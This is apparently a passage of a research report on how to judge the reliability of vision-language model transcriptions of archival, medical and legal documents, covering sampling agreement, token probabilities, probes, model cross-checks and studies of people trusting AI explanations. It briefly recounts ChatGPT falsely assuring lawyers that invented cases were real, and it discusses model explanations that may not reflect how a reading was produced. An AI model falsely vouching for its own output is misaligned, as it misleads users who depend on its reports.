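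In the worked example, "Hopkins" has a probability of 59% and "Hoskins" 41% at temperature 1. The chance that five runs all give the same name is

0.59⁵ + 0.41⁵ ≈ 0.08

so the runs would disagree about 92% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, they would disagree about 90% of the time.

The app would flag the name much less often. If three runs give "Hopkins" and the reference is one of them, the name scores 60%, which is above the threshold. Assuming the surname doesn't affect which run becomes the reference, the name would fall below 50% only about 30% of the time at temperature 1. Checking every word on which the runs disagree is therefore safer, though on the Gospel page that means checking 25 words instead of 11.

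Five runs cost five times as much as one. The method also requires sampling at a temperature above 0, since Humphries's runs of Gemini at temperature 0 were almost identical.

### Changing the image slightly

Another way to get several readings is to keep greedy decoding and change the image. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made four slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled versions of each picture and had a model read these and the original. Their program discards any answer that is too long for the visible writing. It then accepts the most common reading if at least half of the remaining answers match it and the others aren't too different. Otherwise, the picture goes to a person or a stronger program.

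The tests used three models and photographs of single words and short pieces of text. With LLaVA-Phi3, a small open model, the program accepted 89.5% of the words in one collection. It cut runaway answers, where the number of errors is at least twice the length of the correct text, from 33.7 per thousand to 0.3. A filter based on average token probability, set to accept about as many words, left 19.6 per thousand. That filter had no length check, which probably explains part of the difference.

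The accepted readings were still wrong 23% of the time, compared with 87% for the rejected ones. The method sorted the words well, but shifting the page slightly can't reveal an error that doesn't depend on the ink's exact position. If a model writes "Hopkins" because the name is familiar, it will probably write it again when the page moves by a few pixels.

Source Library's *How Consistent Is AI OCR?* (2026) describes a similar but accidental comparison. A collection of early printed books contained 1,448 pages that someone had photographed twice, and Gemini 3 Flash had transcribed both photographs. The median difference between the two transcriptions was 1.8% of characters, and one pair in five matched exactly. The pairs that differed most were nearly all blank pages, endpapers and bindings, where one transcription might be "blank" and the other a description of the paper.

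Source Library treats the 1.8% as the minimum error rate, but the true minimum is half that, because only one of the two transcriptions has to be wrong wherever they differ. The comparison sets no maximum, since both transcriptions can contain the same mistake.

### Token probabilities

Sampling agreement is a rough estimate of the token probabilities, which the model calculates exactly in a single run. With five runs, the agreement score can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

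A line contains many tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. Duan and Guo (2026), in *HistoRAG*, describe a system that answers questions about scanned books of local history. For a line *ℓ* with *n* tokens, it calculates

confidence(*ℓ*) = exp( (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*) ), over every token *tᵢ* in the line

A line's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The system uses it to rank badly read passages lower in searches. Duan and Guo also define a second measure, the lowest token probability in the line. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and the surname has 59%, the lowest probability is 59%, but the line's confidence is still 94%, so the average barely reflects the doubt about the surname.

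The strongest results on handwriting come from *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, which uses the lowest token probability in each field of a register. Staff give a page a quick check if every field reaches 99%, and a full review otherwise. On index pages from villages outside the training data, 53% of pages reached that threshold. Of those 2,702 pages, 19 (0.7%) contained an error.

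Accuracy was below 99% in 5 of the 15 villages. The team had also seen some of the test villages when it chose the threshold. When it set a threshold on other villages, with a statistical safety margin, the result was almost the same (98.9%).

The threshold was almost useless for the owners' names and addresses, which are the closest thing to ordinary prose in these registers. Only 0.6% of these passages reached it, because a passage of about 150 characters has many tokens and at least one is nearly always below 99%. The lowest token probability still ranked the passages well, with an AUROC of 0.946. For a page of prose, it therefore makes more sense to check the passages with the lowest scores first than to rely on a fixed threshold.

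The probability of a field's first token was a poor guide on the index pages, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), however, tested seven models on degraded documents and found that the first token's probability did better than the average over all tokens. The type of text may explain the difference. A model can misread any digit of a clerk's plot number, but if it splits the surname "Hopkins" into "Hop" and "kins", nearly all the doubt is in "Hop", because "kins" is almost certain to follow. The lowest token probability in the field would reflect the doubt in both cases.

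Only some commercial services return token probabilities. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) obtained them for GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, along with the five most probable tokens at each position. A historian could see from such a list that "Hos" was nearly as probable as "Hop". GPT-4o is now an old model, so it is worth checking whether a service offers the same data for its current models.

### Probes on internal states

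A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from a network's internal vectors whether an answer is right. Training one requires access to those vectors and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with other methods on questions about text in pictures and videos. It measures abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which a method accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

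| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a rating from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement of five samples | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Probes on internal vectors | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes performed best with both models, but with Gemma they beat sampling agreement by only about one point. In three of the four sets of questions, they worked best on the middle layers. The last layers, which determine the token probabilities, apparently carry a weaker signal of error.

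The probes' advantage over sampling agreement mostly disappeared on unfamiliar material. For both models, Yao and colleagues trained probes on each of the four question sets and tested them on the other three. Sampling agreement had the higher average accuracy in seven of these eight comparisons. An archive that trains a probe on one clerk's letters might see a similar drop with another clerk's.

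Users can't access the internal vectors of commercial models, but they can probe a different model instead. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3 Flash extracts details from a business document and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, locates each one on the page. A probe then uses the open model's vectors to judge whether Gemini's value is right. On familiar kinds of document, the probe had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.730 for a classifier that used only the probabilities of the coordinates the open model wrote.

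On two unfamiliar kinds of form, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.54 and 0.80. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms greatly improved results on a related task, judging whether the open model had found the right place. An archive could adapt this design to check Gemini's transcriptions, though it would probably need some corrected pages from each new collection.

### Whether an answer survives without the image

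A model can be confident in an answer that comes entirely from its language prior. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, train a probe to allow for this. They record the model's internal state just before it answers a question about an image, then record it again with the image replaced by a black one. The probe turns each state into a confidence score. For each question that the model answered correctly, training adds a penalty of

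max(0, *γ* − (confidence with the image − confidence with the black image))

where *γ* is the gap the researchers require between the two scores. If *γ* is 0.3 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.2. The probe thus learns to lower its confidence when the model's state looks much as it would without an image. After training, it needs only the real image.

Across five open models and seven sets of questions, this probe averaged an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.07, both the best of the eight methods tested. The questions were about photographs, medical images and charts, and none of the sets tested transcription. The probe gives only one score per question because it uses the state before the answer begins. A full transcription would therefore get one score per page, and the historian would have to ask about the surname separately. Image gain avoids this limit by giving a figure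 for each token.

An answer that doesn't depend on the image can still be right. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They hardly changed in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and question set. On its own, this measure usually predicted errors poorly on questions about what an image shows, with AUROCs mostly between 0.45 and 0.60. In transcription, a model that fills in a half-hidden "University" from the rest of the sentence may rely very little on the ink, and the word will usually be correct.

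### Adding a second system

A second system helps most if its errors differ from the first one's. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, observe that models that read a text correctly produce the same transcription, while models that misread it tend to produce different ones. They tested two methods on transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages, which people had graded for accuracy. In one, a second model transcribed the page and software measured how far the two texts differed. In the other, the second model graded the first transcription against the page.

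The researchers scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of pages assigned to a grade that belong there with the share of that grade's pages that the method finds. Comparing texts scored 48 to 51 out of 100, depending on the second model, and asking for a grade scored 36 to 40. With GPT-4o as the second model, comparing texts was better at finding the worst pages (65 against 48), while asking for a grade was better at recognising the best (72 against 57). Comparing texts is therefore the better choice for an archive that wants to find its failed pages first.

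Two vision-language models may be biased towards the same words, so comparing a model's output with that of an older kind of recogniser can be more useful. In the Greek and Arabic tests, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that some vision-language models got stuck repeating text or added formatting codes, and all five occasionally put Latin letters into Arabic lines. The older recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, did none of this. Vision-language models can also differ from one another. Gardella and colleagues noticed that Surya, a model specialised for documents, corrected the Uruguayan typists' spelling less than the others did, but often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones.

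Comparing a good system with a much weaker one produces many false alarms. In the Uruguayan test, Qwen 3.6 got 5% of the words wrong on a typical page and docTR got 25% wrong. The two texts would therefore differ in at least a fifth of the words, most of which Qwen would have transcribed correctly.

Kumar combines several signals to reduce this problem. GPT-4o reads each invoice twice, with different prompts. When prompted for the value of a particular field, it tends to supply something even if the field is missing. It tends to leave out less conspicuous values when prompted to list the ones it finds. A classifier uses the agreement between the two readings, along with token probabilities, image sharpness, text position and the output of Amazon's text recognition program. The table compares how well different signals separated right values from wrong ones.

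| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier using the recognition program's output | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 |

The table overstates the benefit of combining signals. The first three rows are raw scores, while the classifiers were trained on 1,072 labelled fields. A classifier that used several statistics of the token probabilities, including the lowest probability, already raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880. The test set was also small, with only 267 fields, about 70 of them wrong. On receipts, the full classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining.

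A historian can try the two prompts without a classifier by asking for the surname in line 4 in one conversation and a transcription of the whole page in another. If the names differ, at least one reading is wrong.

### Errors that every run repeats

These methods are good at finding words for which two readings have similar probabilities, but a strong language prior can make a wrong reading look certain. In the earlier case of a fairly legible but very rare name, the model gave the correct name a probability of 9% and a more familiar one 91%. The chance that five runs would all give the wrong name is 62% at temperature 1 and 83% at temperature 0.7.

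If the prior against the correct name were 100,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, the wrong name would have a probability of 99.9%. It would pass the threshold from the Bengali registers and appear in all five runs 99.5% of the time.

Models do make confident errors of this kind. Zhang shows six questions about images that three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant part of the image hardly affected their answers. Different models also tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models (0 would mean no relationship). A second vision-language model is therefore not a fully independent check, which fits with Humphries's finding that three models from two companies misread 33 words in exactly the same way.

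Suppose two systems each misread 10% of the names in an archive. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread about 1% of the names, and they will seldom write the same wrong name. If half of each system's errors come from replacing the same names with the same familiar surnames, the two will agree on a wrong name for at least 5% of the names, and comparing their transcriptions won't flag any of these errors.

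Token probabilities cannot reveal omitted lines, because they exist only for text that the model wrote. Mattingly's app underlines places where some runs include text that the reference lacks, but it shows nothing if all the runs skip the same line. Vision-language models skipped parts of pages in the Uruguayan test. Older recognisers usually divide a page into lines before reading it, so an archive can compare their line count with the number of lines in the model's transcription. For a single letter, the historian can count the lines in the photograph.

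## Using model explanations and confidence in scholarly and high-stakes work

A historian can treat the explanation "the third letter has the descender of a 'p'" as evidence of why the model wrote "Hopkins" or as a suggestion about what to check on the page. The experiments on faithfulness and introspection give only weak grounds for believing that the stroke led the model to that reading. But the historian can still check whether the third letter has a descender, however the model came up with the explanation.

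Even if the model wrote "Hopkins" only because the name is familiar, and cited the descender afterwards to justify it, the historian can still enlarge the image, find the stroke and compare it with the writer's other letters. If it looks like the long "s" in "passed" a few lines down, the name is probably "Hoskins". The explanation would then be wrong about both why the model chose the name and what the letter is, but it would still have led the historian to the right stroke, as a pencil note from an unknown reader could have.

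A suggestion can also be true without being evidence for a particular reading. If this writer's long "s" drops below the line as often as the "p" does, a stroke below the line doesn't help the historian choose between the two names. The historian has to consider which other letters could have left the same mark, and an explanation in favour of one name is unlikely to include them.

A reader can't check a stated confidence of "90%" against the page. The number is useful only if someone has compared the model's earlier confidence figures with correct readings of similar documents.

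### Omitted lines and invented names

Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine’s Silences*, describes using a model to transcribe 19th-century registers of the royal prison in Havana, which fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. The project has one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow. He finds the model quick and mostly accurate, but it typically errs by leaving something out, such as a marginal note, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Someone reading only the transcription might assume that a man who died in the prison had served his sentence.

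Asking "why?" doesn't help when the model leaves something out, because the historian has no word to ask about. Sanjurjo points out that a person who checks the transcription against the page will notice an invented detail, but will find an omission only by looking for one.

*The Fish-Voiced Priest* (2026), a Source Library research note written with AI assistance, describes a model explaining a word that wasn't on the page. The page came from a manuscript of Greek alchemical texts in a tenth-century hand. In the printed edition of 1887–88, a priest answers "in a thin voice" (*ischnophōnōs*) and says "I am Ion". The model read the adverb as *ichthyophōnos*, "fish-voiced", and turned "I am Ion" into a plea to be left alone. In a note, it added that the word probably referred to a "silent or aquatic-themed initiate".

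A specialist would probably find the fish suspicious and check the manuscript, but a reader without Greek would see a fluent translation and might trust it more because of the learned note beside it. When Source Library had the same model transcribe all 393 text pages twice, the two runs agreed on only about 62% of the Greek words. The cause may be the difficult script or the scan, which has only about 892 by 1,143 pixels for a whole page. The site now uses the printed edition as the main text and shows the AI transcription beside it as a labelled aid. Most archival letters have no printed edition to use in this way.

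In the Uruguayan archive, a wrong name could affect a human-rights investigation. The archive holds over 3 million pages, mainly from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and researchers use such records to identify victims and reconstruct state violence. Gardella and colleagues found that models added names to lists of people even where the typing was clear. They expect names and dates to be especially prone to such errors because they are hard to infer from the surrounding text. A false entry could connect someone with events they had no part in.

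The records are also sensitive, so the team tested only models it could run without sending images to an outside company. An archive with similar restrictions may not be able to use the most accurate commercial models.

### Experiments on whether people accept wrong answers

Checking a reading takes effort, and a good explanation can make that effort seem unnecessary. Researchers have tested this with several other tasks, but apparently not with transcription.

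Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictitious language model. Half of the replies were wrong. Each reply contained an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted in the main conditions of the two studies.

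| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions: answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Factual questions: answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Exam problems: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems: answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam problems: answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
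| Exam problems: answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers to the factual questions more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. They therefore overstate their result when they call such explanations persuasive but not informative. The 3.8-point increase is uncertain because each group had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, which makes the difference about four judgments. The benefit of giving arguments on both sides is also uncertain, since it led to only about seven fewer wrong answers being accepted than with the answer alone.

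Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided explanations got the most favourable ratings, 83%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning the model had written before answering. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, so they couldn't be accounts of how the first model had reached its answer. This result is more worrying for anyone who uses explanations as evidence about the model.

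Most participants in these two studies had no simple way to check the answers, except where the factual questions came with links to sources. These participants were therefore more like readers who can't read old German handwriting than experienced editors.

A study of chest X-rays comes closer to transcription, because the participants had some training and could look at the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 X-rays each. An AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, for each one and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for a quarter of the images, and for the others it gave a written explanation, a heat map of the regions that had influenced its suggestion, or both.

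When the suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The written explanations did the most harm when their statements about the X-ray were mostly correct, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than they were without any explanation. An explanation that supports a wrong reading by citing a descender that is really on the page could mislead a historian in the same way. Yet participants liked the written explanations best. Across all the images, including those with right suggestions and those with wrong ones, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

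Explanations can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 80 people answer questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. Those who saw explanations also agreed with its right answers more often.

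In another of their experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation in words or a heat map, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence had increased.

The difference may be that readers can check an answer to a verbal logic question largely from the written argument, but can check an answer to a visual puzzle only by looking at the picture again. If so, a model's explanations should help historians more when they cite context than when they cite the shape of the ink. A reader can tell from the transcription whether "University" fits the sentence, but has to look at the manuscript to see whether a letter has a tail.

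People who read a model's explanation of a transcription may spend less time checking the manuscript image. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which participants who saw explanations of AI advice spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to check. They didn't accept more of the advice, so the experiment shows a change in attention but no harm to their decisions. In manuscript work, though, the same change would draw attention away from the image, which is the only evidence for the reading.

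### Checking and recording a reading

No editing or archival body seems to have issued rules for models' explanations of their readings. The closest is Sanjurjo's account, which the Royal Historical Society published in September 2026 in a series on AI and history teaching. It is one historian's advice, not the society's policy. His project uses two blind readings of each page and records confidence separately for each field. It separates what is written on the page from what someone inferred, and it logs corrections in sequence instead of overwriting the earlier text. People make any decision that changes the meaning of a record.

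An archive can adapt this procedure for letters. The image should already be open next to the text, because readers may not click a link to it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some programs make the comparison easier. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), Hunyuan OCR supplies the coordinates of each word, so software can highlight the word on the page, though the highlight doesn't show why the model read it that way.

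The archive should also record the model, its version, the date, the full prompt and the settings. *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, by the DAISY Consortium, which develops accessible formats for books, shows why the prompt matters. The consortium used Gemini 3.5 Flash to convert a 317-page printed report. In about 70,000 words, the model made four unwanted changes, one of which turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". When told to copy the text character for character, without correcting anything, it made between zero and two changes in each of five new runs and always got the surname right.

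Question marks on uncertain words should be based on measured signals, such as disagreement between runs or a low token probability, but these will miss some errors. In the same test, a program called Marker changed "denturist", someone who makes and fits dentures, to "dentist" in all seven runs, and Mistral's service changed the place name "Portapique" to "Portuguese" in all five of its runs. Someone therefore needs to check every name, date and number against the image, including those with no question mark. To find omissions, they also need to make a separate pass, comparing each line of the image, including the margins, with the text.

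Finally, the archive should label the model's commentary as generated text and store it apart from the editor's notes. A record for the doubtful surname might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visible on the page | "Ho", a faded letter with a stroke below the line, "kins" |
| Editor's reading | [Hoskins?] |
| Editor's reason | The stroke resembles the long "s" of "passed" in line 9 |
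| Model's readings | "Hopkins" in three runs, "Hoskins" in two |
| Model, prompt and settings | Name and version, date, full prompt, temperature |
| Generated commentary | "The third letter has the descender of a 'p'" |
| Checked by | Editor's initials and date |
| What would settle it | A clear signature or a parish register |

The last row follows Sanjurjo's advice that students should say what evidence would settle an unknown. With the record, a later reader can also reject the editor's choice without rerunning the model, which the company may have withdrawn by then.

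### Medical and legal documents

A faint decimal point on a handwritten prescription could be the only difference between 1.0 mg and 10 mg. If a model transcribes "10 mg" and explains that there is no decimal point after the 1, a pharmacist can check that spot. The explanation doesn't guarantee that the dose is right, that the model examined that spot before writing the number, or that it transcribed the whole prescription. If the image leaves any doubt, the pharmacist has to ask the prescriber.

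With a will or a witness statement, too, a person who has compared the transcription with the original can vouch for it and answer questions about the comparison. A model's statement that it checked every line is itself generated text, like ChatGPT's assurance to the New York lawyers that its invented cases were real.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but this explanation is different from a model's account of itself. The official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

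The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, migration and the administration of justice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right, or where the law makes an exception.

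An immigration authority might make such a decision if it refused an application because of how an AI system classed as high-risk read a birth record, whereas a historian who publishes a letter does not. The authority would then have to explain how it had used the reading and why it refused the application. Forwarding the model's sentence about a descender would probably not be enough, because that sentence describes neither the procedure nor the authority's decision.

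According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to be in force already but will probably have little practical effect until then.

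### The case for keeping model commentaries

Defenders of commentaries like Baggett's can point to how accurate the transcriptions have become. In Humphries's test on English handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro got fewer than 1% of the characters wrong, not counting punctuation and capitals. The DAISY testers found only four unwanted changes in a long printed report.

Vision-language models can also save a lot of labour. In *Quid est VERITAS?*, Bassanini, Biancardi and colleagues (2026) used one on a modern printed edition of a Renaissance chronicle of Milan. The model made 67.6% fewer word errors than the commercial program their library uses, and the whole job, including correction by hand, took about a third of the time. An archive that saves that much time can use some of it for checking.

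When errors are rare, explanations have few chances to mislead readers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 names in a transcription are wrong, and readers react to explanations as they did in the factual questions of Kim and colleagues. With explanations, they would accept about five more of the 100 wrong names and about 1,090 more of the 9,900 right ones. That is worthwhile for a family historian but may not be for a human-rights archive, because a wrong name can harm someone, while needlessly doubting a right one means checking the image. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the study's questions were chosen to mislead people.

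Commentary can also expose an error. Gemini's note on the supposedly crossed-out word in the Carroll letter was specific enough for Chagué to refute it from the image. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, a mismatch between the commentary and the page or transcription shows a historian where to check, whether or not the commentary is faithful.

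These are good reasons to keep the commentaries, though perhaps in a different form. Baggett's prompt could ask for the strongest argument against each doubtful reading as well as the argument for it, and the exhibit could show the image first. He could also test whether the commentaries help people validate the work, as he believes, by planting some errors in the transcriptions, giving the commentaries to half of a group of volunteers, and counting how many errors each half finds.
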